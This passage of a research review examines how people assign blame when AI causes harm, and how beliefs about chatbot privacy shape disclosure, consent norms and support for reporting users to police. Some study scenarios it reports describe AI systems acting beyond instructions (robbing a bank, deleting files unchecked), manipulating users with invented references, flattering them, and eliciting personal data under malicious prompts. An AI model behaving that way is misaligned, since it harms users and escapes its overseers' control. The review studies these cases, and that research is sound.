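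Those who did cross a line never mentioned the money in their explanations. One participant raised the company's share of fault for the leaked manuscript from 10% to 51%, exactly the percentage needed. In explaining the change, the participant assumed that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, which the story did not say. This person may have decided that the company should pay and then found a reason to blame it, but one example cannot establish that.

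### Whether human-like language changes who gets the blame

Companies and journalists often write that an AI "thinks" or "decides". Critics worry that such language makes a program seem like an independent agent, which might draw blame away from the people behind it.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of human-like language about AI on 815 Americans with no background in computing. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. About half read a version with human-like language, in which they read that "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do". The rest read a plain version, in which nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants looked at six short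 stories about harm involving AI and, for each, ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from most to least responsible, without ties.

The language made little or no difference. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no effect" over "some effect" for all three parties in the combined results. For the articles about language models alone, they also favoured no effect for the developer but were inconclusive for the user and the AI. Average ranks moved by about a tenth of a place or less between the two sets of stories, whichever version people had read.

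The other 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. But their rankings of users and developers barely changed, so views about who is responsible may be harder to change than views about whether AI is good or bad.

The stories may have hidden an effect. Both groups read sentences such as "the chatbot gives incorrect information" and saw "the AI system itself" as an option, so both had already seen AI presented as something that acts and can be responsible. The experiment also covered only one sitting, so it cannot rule out an effect from years of reading that AI thinks.

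Evidence is mixed on whether people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo in which seeing a mind in an AI led people to blame it more and the human involved less. Among Nguyen's mock jurors, the connection was weak at most. The fault they assigned to the AI had a correlation of 0.12 with how far they thought AI systems can plan and control themselves, and the confidence interval included zero.

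### Who people blame when a chatbot manipulates them

Those studies involved plain harms, such as stolen money or a ruined book deal. It is less clear what went wrong when a chatbot flatters someone or invents evidence to sound convincing. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users about such behaviour. All were between 18 and 29, and many studied or worked in computing.

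Each participant compared 11 pairs of chatbot answers without knowing that one answer in each pair was manipulative and the other neutral. They noticed the manipulation in 83% of the pairs. In one scenario, which the researchers call opaque reasoning, the chatbot gave a list of authoritative-looking academic references, some of them made up. Thirteen participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user.

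Two people is too small a difference between the number who blamed the model and the number who blamed the company to be meaningful in a sample this small. The low number who blamed the user is more informative, although the scenario gave people little reason to blame someone who had only asked a question. The interviewers asked about responsibility only if a participant had seen something manipulative, which may be why the three numbers do not add up to 34. They also mentioned the model, the company and the user as possible answers, and some people might not otherwise have thought of blaming the model.

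People may mean different things by "the model." In Wang and colleagues' study of hotel bookings, some people who drew ChatGPT may have meant OpenAI too. Someone who blames "the model" for a false reference could also mean the product and everyone who made it. Shi and colleagues trace the manipulation to design and training, and do not attribute any intention to the model.

### How the answer options affect the result

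The four studies seem to disagree about whom people blame most. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the stories the studies used and the answers people could give.

| Study | How people answered | Who came first | What the format hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and Lagnado | Separate ratings from 0 to 100 | The user, AI or developer, depending on the story | How people would divide a fixed amount of blame |
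| Nguyen and colleagues | Shares that add up to 100% | It depended on the story | A belief that nobody is at fault for part of the harm |
| Hou and colleagues | Ranking without ties | The user, on average | Whether the gap between two parties is large or small |
| Shi and colleagues | Interview answers, with examples mentioned | The model, narrowly, for the invented references | How much blame each party deserves |

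On average, people in Hou's study ranked the user at about 1.8, the developer at about 2.0 and the AI at about 2.2, where 1 is the most responsible. Random ranking would average 2.0 for all three, so no party was far ahead. The user probably came first because most of the stories are about someone who relies on an AI's answer without checking it, such as a student who copies a wrong answer into his homework, though in one story the user deliberately runs a disinformation campaign.

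Some of the labels were also ambiguous. In two of Hou's stories, a restaurant's chatbot answers customers' questions incorrectly. The restaurant could be "the user", because it uses the chatbot, or the "deployer", because it offers the chatbot to others. A participant who blamed the restaurant could have put either one first. The combined option also makes it impossible to tell whether people blame the company that trained the model or the business that offered it to customers.

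The AI's score depends heavily on the format. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, it received an average of 78 points for blame, while nearly two-thirds of Nguyen's mock jurors gave it no fault in either story. The AI behaved much worse in the bank story, and blame is a looser idea than legally relevant fault. People can also blame an AI on a separate scale without blaming anyone else less, whereas a mock juror has to take every percentage point given to the AI from someone else.

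A few results do not depend much on the format. Many people will hold an AI responsible when given the option, but they seldom blame it alone. When a story describes a company's carelessness, people blame the company heavily even if the AI acted without instructions. People's judgments also depend heavily on what the user asked for, as the bank stories show.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone deserves the blame for what a sufficiently independent AI does. Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in 2004. The argument has four steps:

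1. It is fair to blame people only for what they could control and foresee.
2. An AI that learns can behave in ways that its makers did not choose and could not predict, and that its user did not request.
3. Neither the makers nor the user can then fairly take the blame for that behaviour.
4. The AI cannot take it either, because it does not understand right and wrong and punishment means nothing to it.

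The usual reply challenges the third step. A company may be unable to predict that its AI will rob a particular bank on a particular day, but it can know that an untested AI with internet access might do serious damage. If it releases the AI anyway, people can blame it for that choice. A smaller gap remains for harm that occurs even though everyone took proper care. The law can still make someone pay in such cases, as strict product liability does, but that does not settle who is to blame.

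Carro and Lagnado write that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still blamed humans when the AI acted independently. The results do show that people don't behave as if there were a gap, since participants rated each party on a separate scale and could have given everyone a low score, but on average did not. Nguyen's format could not have revealed a gap, because the shares of responsibility had to add up to 100%.

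But the argument is about whom it is fair to blame, so a survey of whom people actually blame cannot refute it. The bank stories are also a poor test of the argument because the developer in them either ignored the results of its safety tests or failed to test properly, and supporters of the argument could agree that a careless company deserves blame. A better test would use a story in which the developer did everything right.

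The user whose AI robbed a bank after he talked about his political plans comes closest. He gave no instruction, so the argument implies that he deserves no blame, but people gave him 49 points. They may have been unfair to him. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person nearest to an automated system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because that person can be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. However, participants also rated his ability to foresee the hack at 41 out of 100. Many of them apparently thought he should have expected trouble, and by their own standards some blame was fair.

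They gave the AI 73 points in the same story. People put much of the blame on the AI itself where the philosophers see a gap in responsibility. The fourth step rules out blaming the AI.

### Whether blaming the AI lets the company off

Carro and Lagnado's ratings suggest that people mostly blame the AI in addition to the company, rather than in place of it. When the AI chose to rob the bank instead of following orders, its blame rose from 49 to 68, while the developer's went from 78 to 82. The comparison is imperfect because the developer also behaved differently in the two stories, but there is no sign that people blamed the developer less because they blamed the AI more. If they did, companies would benefit whenever people thought of their AI as acting on its own.

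More than three-quarters of the developer's blame was added to the total rather than taken from the user and the AI. In the first experiment, the user and the AI received 123 points between them. With a careless developer in the story, the three parties received 187. The developer received 82 of those points, while the user and the AI together lost 18 or 19.

When people divide a fixed total of blame, any share they give the AI leaves less for the company or someone else. Two of Nguyen's mock jurors divided it differently in the story about the deleted files. One treated the AI as a separate party with its own fault, giving it 65% of the blame for deleting the data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. The other gave the AI 35% but traced its actions back to the company, adding that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer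 allow it to".

The same difference appeared in the hotel-booking drawings, where some people treated Gemini as separate from Google and others did not. Only people who see the chatbot and the company as separate can easily blame one and excuse the other, and they might well do so after reading that an AI acted on its own. None of the four studies asked how participants pictured the company behind the AI, so this connection is only a guess.

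## How these beliefs affect trust and what people disclose

Someone who believes that nobody reads her chats has less reason to be careful than someone who expects a contractor or the police to see them. But she may not reveal more, because people also consider how badly they need an answer and where else they could get one.

Most of the evidence comes from interviews, in which people explain their own behaviour and may be mistaken about its causes. There are also surveys, counts of online posts and some randomised tests, but most of the relevant tests measured how people felt rather than what they typed.

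### Confiding in a chatbot that seems to care

People may tell chatbots so much because they treat the chatbot as somebody who cares about them. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 American users in the summer of 2025. They recruited through Prolific without mentioning privacy, and accepted only people who had felt empathy from a chatbot at least once. All 21 had used a chatbot for therapy or companionship.

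Participants' descriptions of empathy had five parts: understanding someone, sharing their emotions, caring about them, expressing support, and helping. Almost all participants (the paper's term for 16 to 20 of the 21) considered a chatbot's empathy a programmed imitation. Most thought that sharing emotions and caring were the parts a chatbot could not do.

Even so, almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic. One woman had talked to a chatbot at length about her father's death. It brought up things she had told it before, and replied that her feelings made sense. People can evidently confide in a chatbot without believing that it cares. One man even found the lack of real empathy helpful, because he felt less embarrassed telling personal things to a computer program. But the woman who had lost her father said she would be less open about her trauma if the chatbot seemed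 too robotic.

A few participants drew conclusions about the company from the chatbot's manner. One man assumed that the makers of Flourish, a chatbot he saw as intended to be empathic, gave security a high priority, so he was more willing to share personal details with it than with ChatGPT. But a chatbot's warm tone is not evidence of how long the company keeps chats or who reads them.

Empathy sometimes had the opposite effect. The same man felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then sympathised with his irritation instead of fixing the problem. A woman with a similar experience said it made her less open.

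In these accounts, empathy may encourage disclosure, but disclosure may also produce the empathy, since a person who mentions a death will get a more sympathetic reply than one who asks for a recipe. The study also excluded people who had never found a chatbot empathic, so it can't show whether they disclose less.

Most participants did nothing to protect their privacy in these conversations. A few typed their messages because they found it easier to get carried away when speaking. When Cao and colleagues asked what would help, some participants suggested changes to the chatbot's empathy, such as a switch to turn it off. One man who had asked a chatbot about grief did not want its sympathy when he later needed a quick answer in the same chat.

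About half the participants also wanted to know who could access their conversations. One wanted an independent body to confirm that companies delete temporary chats, and another suggested automatic deletion after a few months or a year. A third participant wanted a password for individual conversations, which would keep out a partner who shares the computer but would not by itself keep out the company.

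Disclosure can also increase gradually. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026), many users of AI companions described telling their companions more as they came to seem more human. Several worried less about the company having too much of their data than about it losing the data. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks such as drafting emails and moved on to personal matters, often without noticing. People who disclose more in such small steps may never stop to think about where their data goes.

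*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three models with four system prompts. Malicious instructions led people to reveal personal information. This supports the idea that a chatbot's conversational style affects disclosure, but a chatbot can get people to reveal information without changing what they believe about the company that receives it.

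### Holding back and switching tools

Some people who expect others to see their chats hold back. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people who had asked a general-purpose chatbot about sexual or reproductive health. Fourteen were women and four were non-binary. Half lived in states that ban abortion and half in states where it is legal. Since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, researchers have warned that prosecutors could use people's digital data in abortion cases.

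Fifteen of the 18 participants felt comfortable or neutral about asking a chatbot about reproductive health in general, and 11 had included personal details such as their age, symptoms or menstrual cycle dates. Twelve felt differently about abortion. Six believed that the authorities might obtain chats with a subpoena, and nine worried about government access or surveillance. OpenAI's rules require US authorities to have a search warrant or equivalent to get the content of chats, so the six were roughly right about the risk but wrong about the legal procedure. A participant in Tennessee said that people in states with abortion bans should assume their data goes straight to the authorities.

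Seventeen participants gave a view on asking a chatbot about abortion:

| | Had asked or would ask | Would not ask |
|---|---|---|
| States that ban abortion | 2 | 6 |
| States where abortion is legal | 5 | 4 |

The difference fits the idea that legal risk makes people hold back, but in a group this small, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about a third of the time. People's explanations are better evidence than the counts. The six in states with bans gave legal risk as their main reason, while some of the four elsewhere preferred more reliable sources.

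Fifteen participants left things out, which was the most common precaution. One woman wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage but decided against it because she did not want to share that. Another kept her questions general and accepted general answers.

Fourteen participants had deleted chats or said they would, although 15 believed the company would probably keep copies. At least 11 must have been in both groups. The two positions are compatible, because deleting a chat still hides it from anyone who picks up the phone.

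About a quarter of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed about using chatbots for mental health took technical measures to make it harder to trace their questions to them. One person asked about period cramps from a separate account, in a private browser window, over a VPN, which hides a user's internet address. Even with these steps, the company still receives the question. Many others found privacy policies so hard to read that they skipped or skimmed them and carried on without protection. Only three participants had used the chatbot's own privacy settings.

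Some people change tools instead. Several of Vecchione's participants chose Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's privacy promises at the time, and others used temporary chats. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study about chatbots that remember past conversations, people limited what they shared, disguised details or refused to use the memory.

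Interviews with users probably understate how much people hold back. Someone frightened enough to avoid chatbots altogether would not have qualified for Kaleva's study.

### Disclosing anyway

Many people expect what they tell chatbots to be exposed, but share personal information anyway. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive, yet people still discuss their health and finances with chatbots. The heaviest users in Gumusel's survey saw more risk than others, so seeing risk evidently does not stop people from using chatbots, and heavy use may teach them about it.

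One possible reason is resignation, the feeling that protecting oneself is pointless. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) is based on about 2.5 million posts made from December 2022 to July 2024 on r/ChatGPT, the largest Reddit community about chatbots. A language model trained for the task classified 30,240 of them, or 1.2%, as about security or privacy. The researchers read a sample and described four attitudes. Cautious users removed names from their prompts or ran models on their own computers. Inquisitive users asked how the services handled data, and dismissive users thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Resigned users saw no way to protect themselves, and one wrote, "At some point, I gave up."

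Resigned and dismissive users may type the same things. Dismissive users think the exchange is fair, while resigned users object to it but assume that companies will get their data anyway. Resigned users might therefore behave differently if offered a protection they believed would work. Ali and colleagues measured how common each concern was, not how common each attitude was, so their study shows that resignation exists but not how much disclosure it explains.

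Vecchione and colleagues add a third reason, which is that people have no better option. One participant could not afford therapy at $200 a session or even at a reduced rate. Others did not want to burden their friends. One woman reasoned that companies would take her data whatever she did, so she might as well get something out of it. Her reasoning combines resignation with a calculation of benefit, so the motives are hard to separate even in one person.

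In a study of 18 people by Vecchione and colleagues, those who knew a lot about data practices were not reliably more worried or more careful than others. The researchers conclude that continued use is not evidence of trust, and that telling people about risks does little for those who lack alternatives. They acknowledge that they considered current AI governance inadequate before they began, and the sample is too small to rule out a connection between knowledge and caution. But their warning against treating use as trust is sound, because a person with no other source of help may use a service she distrusts.

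Mistaken beliefs can lead people to give up personal data. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey about consulting chatbots on health, in which many people disclosed personal information despite being very concerned about privacy. Some did so for convenience, and some because they believed, at times wrongly, that the chatbot would keep it confidential. Some Reddit users suspected that opting out of training would cost them features such as voice chat. Ali and colleagues found no such difference between accounts with and without training switched on, so anyone who stayed opted in to keep those features did not need to.

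### How concern rises after incidents and new features

Ali and colleagues also examined whether concern on Reddit changed after 38 events, such as product launches, security failures and legal decisions. For each event, they fitted a trend to the daily number of posts about a concern over the seven weeks before and after, and tested whether the level or slope changed.

In March 2023, a bug let ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Posts about personal data and the service's security then increased, and one alarmed user planned to delete their account after getting a refund. Posts about confidential business information increased after reports in April that Samsung employees had leaked company data to ChatGPT. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI drew attention to data sharing between companies, and Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT drew attention to European privacy law.

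New products and features had similar effects. When OpenAI launched a paid plan, people discussed whether paying would keep their chats out of training. When it let businesses build its models into their own products, people worried about sensitive company data and about attacks on those products. When Meta released its Llama 2 model, some people recommended running a model at home instead of sending private code to OpenAI.

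The timing suggests that people's concerns follow the news, but is weak evidence for the effect of any single event. The business launch, the bug, the Italian ban and the Samsung reports all fell in March and April 2023, so their seven-week windows overlap. The number of posts also depends on how many people were active in the community. Most importantly, the study counted what people wrote about privacy on Reddit and did not measure what they typed into ChatGPT, so people who complained about the bug could have kept using the chatbot.

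### Randomised tests of notices and explanations

A direct test would be to tell a random half of a chatbot's users that staff may read their conversations, then compare what the two groups type. None of the experiments below did this, but several changed related beliefs.

*You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026), the closest test of a technical explanation, tried out ways of explaining trusted execution environments to non-experts. These are protected areas like those in Apple's and Google's cloud systems. The explanations had little effect on whether people would use the technology or felt that their data was safe. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had found an effect.

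In Brandimarte and colleagues' experiment with an email app, a privacy warning also had no detectable effect. There is no equally direct test of a label saying that a chatbot runs on the user's own device, only interviews such as West's.

A chatbot's promise to forget had a clearer effect, at least in some conversations. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), people chatted with a bot in two sessions on different days, one about loneliness and relationships and the other about hobbies and interests. The bot introduced itself to one group as a friendly stranger who would not remember what they shared, and to the other as a companion who would remember and get to know them.

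When the personal session came first, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger than to the companion. When the hobbies session came first, the difference in comfort was not significant, and people enjoyed the companion more. The companion's promise to remember could make it feel intrusive, which sometimes happened when it had not first built rapport through easier questions. However, the stranger also promised not to judge, and the companion displayed the previous conversation on the screen, so the effect may not come from beliefs about storage.

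The greater comfort also rested on a promise that was true only of the bot. The researchers logged everything people wrote to the "stranger" too, to fix technical problems and count words, although they did not read it. Commercial chatbots can create the same confusion, because a company may still have a copy of a conversation that its chatbot cannot recall.

Changing how a system uses data may affect trust more than explaining that use. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) found that people trusted an AI agent less, and were less willing to use it, when it personalised its work without regard to their privacy preferences. They trusted it more if it respected those preferences or did not personalise at all.

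Experiments on other notices help explain why a warning might fail. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested notices on 1,500 people in the UK who talked with a persuasive chatbot. A notice that they were talking to an AI did not change how much the chatbot persuaded them. The difference was within 3.7 points, the margin set in advance for treating two results as equivalent. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its effect. Participants probably already knew they were talking to a machine, but may not have known its purpose.

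New information is not always enough, though. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a study in which 2,800 people discussed a real dispute of theirs with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning that it agrees too readily. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt or whether they wanted to make up with the other person. A privacy notice could similarly make people think worse of a company without changing what they tell it.

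A privacy notice may work better if it appears when someone is about to disclose something and lets them act on it immediately. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports on ten computer science students who used a copy of ChatGPT built for the study in two sessions a few days apart. In the second session, a panel opened when they tried to send names, addresses or similar details. It offered to remove, blur or replace the details, and had shortcuts to ChatGPT's privacy settings. The students had concentrated on their tasks and given little thought to privacy in the first session, but they protected more of the information when they had the panel.

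This test was not randomised, since everyone got the panel in the second session, and the students were handling invented data. The panel also made it easier to protect data, so the students may have changed their behaviour without changing their beliefs. A related paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), points out that studies of earlier tools like this concentrated on short-term awareness, which leaves open whether people stay careful once the panel is gone.

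### Why accurate knowledge can raise or lower trust

Learning the truth can lower or raise trust, depending on what a person believed before. Someone who thought nobody could read her Gemini chats will probably trust Google less when she learns about human reviewers. But a person who thought the police could browse ChatGPT conversations freely may trust OpenAI more after reading that the police normally need a warrant.

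These changes can cancel out in an average. Suppose half of a chatbot's users think there is a 10% chance that someone will read a given chat, the other half think it is 50%, and the truth is 30%. If everyone reads and believes an accurate notice, the first group becomes more worried and the second less worried, but the average estimate stays at 30%. An experiment that measured only average worry would show no effect, even though every participant had learned something. Researchers can avoid this by asking about people's beliefs before showing them the notice.

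Information can also leave people's trust unchanged if they do not believe its source. Explaining secure hardware does little to reassure someone who expects the company to lie about it. Trust may also change without affecting behaviour, as might be the case for the woman who had decided to get some advantage from data that companies would use anyway.

More trust is an improvement only if the service deserves it. Memory displays, which list what a chatbot has stored about a user, can lead people to trust a service more than it deserves. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested several chatbots on 83 personal attributes. In one test, detailed questions revealed 29 attributes that ChatGPT had retained but did not show in its memory list, compared with three for Claude. A user who told ChatGPT more because the list showed little would be relying on an incomplete record.

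Too little trust can also keep people from getting help. The woman who did not ask Copilot about miscarriage kept the subject private, but she went without any help it could have given her. If she had known exactly who could see the question and for how long, she might still not have asked, or she might have found a temporary chat safe enough.

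## What monitoring of their conversations people accept

A patient expects her doctor to share her symptoms with a specialist but not with her employer. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, explains the difference. Every setting has norms about where information shared there may go, and passing the information on violates privacy when it breaks those norms.

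The theory describes a flow of information by five elements: who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. Nissenbaum calls these terms the transmission principle, and they may include confidentiality, consent or a legal requirement. When a man tells a chatbot about his panic attacks, he is both the sender and the subject. The provider is the recipient and is supposed to use his words to answer him. If an employee later reads the chat to see whether the man is in danger, or sends it to the police, that is a new flow of the same information and needs its own justification.

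Chatbots have had much less time than medicine to develop settled norms for sharing information. Researchers can look for emerging norms by describing different flows of information and asking people what they think of each.

### An experiment on sharing ChatGPT conversations

Sarah Tran and colleagues did this with 300 American ChatGPT users in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Each participant read 30 short stories in which their ChatGPT conversations had gone to somebody else. They rated each story from 0 to 100 twice, once for how appropriate this use of their data was and once for how much it would concern them. That gave 9,000 judgements on each scale. Seven details varied at random:

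| Detail | Versions |
|---|---|
| Recipient | A hospital, big tech company, government agency, insurance company, charitable foundation, university computer scientist or university social scientist |
| Country | The United States, the European Union or China |
| Purpose | Eight, including better user experience, advertising, training AI, assessing mental health and fighting terrorism |
| Content | All conversations, or only those about work, relationships, health, or legal and ethical questions |
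| Notice | Asked for consent beforehand, informed, or not informed |
| Anonymity | Anonymised or not |
| Identifying details | Removed or not |

These make 10,080 possible stories. In one, an insurance company in the United States receives a woman's conversations about her health to predict human behaviour. Nobody has told her. The conversations are anonymous but still contain identifying details, which could happen if someone removes the name on her account and leaves in the names she typed.

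The baseline in the statistical model is a story with every safeguard, in which an American hospital receives all of a person's conversations to improve people's experience with AI. This story scores about 41 for appropriateness and 62 for concern. The table shows how the scores change when a safeguard is missing.

| Change to the story | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Informed, but not asked for consent | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
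| Not informed | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |

Appropriateness falls from 41 with the safeguards to 34 without any of them. Both scores are below the midpoint of 50, so the safeguards made sharing somewhat less objectionable but did not make it acceptable to the average participant. The effects are small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was 31.

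Tran and colleagues' figures support the claim that people object to not being told, which is narrower than their conclusion that informed consent matters to users. Stories in which the participant was only informed scored almost the same as those in which someone had asked for consent, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −1.8 to 1.0 points. The stories never mentioned whether the participant had agreed.

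### Why "no effect" does not mean "no preference"

The recipient, purpose, content and country had no detectable effect on either scale. For example, replacing the hospital with a government agency lowered appropriateness ratings by 0.2 points. There are several reasons not to conclude from this that users do not care who gets their chats or why.

The experiment measured the effects of some details more precisely than others. Half the stories were anonymised, but only about a seventh involved a government agency. The confidence interval for the agency's effect is therefore wide, from −2.4 to 1.9 points, and the effect could be as large as that of anonymisation. Tran and colleagues think they are more likely to have missed real effects than to have reported false ones, especially for content and country. The printed results for country also need checking, because the two appropriateness figures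 are identical to two of those for recipients, apparently through a copying mistake.

Opposite reactions could also have cancelled out, if some participants trusted government agencies more than hospitals and others trusted them less.

The way people read the stories may also matter. The recipient, country and purpose shared one long sentence at the start of each story, while notice, anonymity and identifying details each had a short sentence at the end. A participant skimming the thirtieth story might take in only the end. In a pilot, the researchers made people spend at least five seconds on each story. This made the survey noticeably longer, and they dropped the rule. The added time suggests that many people had been spending less than five seconds on a story.

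The strongest reason to think purpose matters comes from the same participants' answers to direct questions. They were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers (63 out of 100), lukewarm about using it to improve search results (48), and mostly unwilling to use it to make their social media posts more popular (27). These questions were not a randomised experiment, and they offered different benefits, but a 36-point gap is hard to explain if people don't care what their chat history is used for.

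Contextual integrity could explain how both results can be true. Personalised answers keep the chats in the setting where the user wrote them. In all 10,080 stories, the chats had left that setting, and people may have disliked that so much that where they went made little difference.

The theory also helps explain why people tell chatbots things they consider sensitive. Although 82% of participants called chats sensitive, 47.0% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 35.3% had discussed their finances. People also tell doctors and accountants sensitive things to get their help. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness has accepted one flow of information, which doesn't imply that she accepts others.

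### An experiment on joining a study

In a second experiment, people made decisions instead of giving ratings. For *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg invited 157 Americans to imaginary studies in which they would talk with an AI. Each participant accepted or declined each of 12 invitations from a pool of 864. On average, they accepted 61%.

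The invitations varied the topic, the model, anonymity, how long the researchers would keep the data, whether it would improve the AI, who else could use it, and whether anyone would ask again before using it for something new. Anonymity had by far the strongest effect. Explicit consent for later uses also made people more willing to accept, and keeping the data indefinitely made them less willing than keeping it for two months.

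Using the data to train the AI did not put people off. They were more willing to take part if their data would help tailor the AI's answers to their needs than if it would not improve the AI. Indefinite storage deterred people most when the data would not be used for training and outside researchers or companies could access it, perhaps because people saw no reason to keep it.

Anonymity mattered much more here than in the ChatGPT experiment, probably because the options differed more. At one extreme, the researchers would link the conversation to the participant's name and email address, and at the other, nobody could trace it to the participant. Participants were also deciding whether to give their data, whereas the ChatGPT users were judging something that had already happened.

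The model was either OpenAI's ChatGPT or "ScienGPT", a fictional model attributed to the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. The choice of model had no detectable effect on whether people took part. But 84% of participants said they were unaware of the distinction between corporate and independent models, so many may not have understood what the choice implied. Also, 90% had used ChatGPT, and that familiarity could have offset distrust of a company. Every invitation described a study run by researchers, so participants may have assumed that only the researchers would receive the data.

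Both experiments are about sharing and reusing data, whereas in safety monitoring a company singles out a conversation for what it contains. Some of the ChatGPT stories mentioned fighting terrorism or assessing mental health, but nobody in them had written anything alarming. Participants who disliked handing over their own chats to fight terrorism might still want the company to report a stranger who was planning an attack.

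### From a flagged message to the police

In September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, employees reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, use contextual integrity to divide such a case into five stages:

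1. The user writes to the AI to get a response.
2. Software scans the text for danger.
3. An employee reads it to decide whether to report it.
4. The police receive it, perhaps with account details, to prevent harm.
5. Prosecutors and courts use it to punish the user.

Although each step may seem small, a person could accept the software and the employee and still object to the prosecution. Nor is every such message clearly a crime, because some laws on threats apply only if the words reached, or could reach, another person.

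Cheon and colleagues propose conditions under which a company may go to the police without a request. They start from three sets of American rules that let people break confidentiality to prevent harm: the health-privacy law HIPAA, the emergency exception for email and messaging companies, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three require serious harm, so the researchers always require it too. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim, so a company could sometimes go to the police without one.

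They also make an exception to the usual requirement that the danger be imminent, since a man who has bought a weapon and described a plan may not have chosen a date. This matters because OpenAI gave the lack of "credible and imminent planning" as its reason for not reporting the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account. The other essential conditions are that the judgement is based on facts in the conversation, a human reviews it, no more information is shared than necessary, and users are told in advance what can lead to a report.

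These are ethical arguments. Cheon and colleagues start from the principle that a company should use chats only to answer the user unless it can justify further use, and they say that they chose this principle themselves rather than observing it as a norm among users. Polls can show whether the public agrees with it, though most have used much cruder questions.

### Support for reporting users to the police

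The best poll is Canadian, from the month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) reports that 77% of 4,005 adults wanted the law to make companies like OpenAI report users who discuss illegal topics. They disagreed about the threshold, and the answers differed a great deal by age and sex:

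| | Report even if only potentially illegal | Report only if illegal | Never | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 32% | 45% | 9% | 15% |
| Men 18–34 | 17% | 47% | 14% | 21% |
| Men 35–54 | 21% | 46% | 19% | 14% |
| Men 55 and over | 43% | 40% | 7% | 10% |
| Women 18–34 | 25% | 51% | 5% | 19% |
| Women 35–54 | 29% | 47% | 6% | 18% |
| Women 55 and over | 46% | 41% | 2% | 11% |

Older people were much more likely to choose the lower threshold. Younger adults tend to use chatbots more, so more of them may have been thinking of their own conversations.

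The question's wording makes the 77% hard to interpret. "Situations like this" would have brought a mass shooting to mind, but "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics" also covers tax evasion and pirated films. The most popular answer, reporting only what is illegal, gives a company little guidance, because talking about a crime is usually not itself a crime. The question also didn't mention that finding dangerous conversations normally means having software check everybody's, and some supporters may not have thought of that.

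*The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence* (El Shennawy, 2026) reports that 77% of responding readers of The Logic, a Canadian business news site, supported requiring chatbot firms to report suspected imminent violence, while 10% were opposed and 13% were unsure. Fewer than 1% greatly trusted large technology companies to protect their personal information. The respondents were subscribers who chose to take part, so the figures do not represent Canadians. Their comments are more useful. One reader was uneasy about companies deciding what counts as a threat, and another doubted that the government could handle the number of reports.

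People can distrust a company and still want it to report threats. A legal duty to report limits the company's freedom to stay silent when a report would be embarrassing or expensive. But the company still decides which conversations meet the legal test, so it keeps the discretion that worried the first reader.

Many Canadians probably worry about privacy and also want a duty to report. In a representative survey of 1,454 people, 79% were concerned about chatbots violating privacy (Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues, 2026, *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots*). If 79% of the population worry about privacy and 77% want a duty to report, at least 56% must do both. This minimum is rough because the two figures come from different samples and different questions.

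### Alerts to parents

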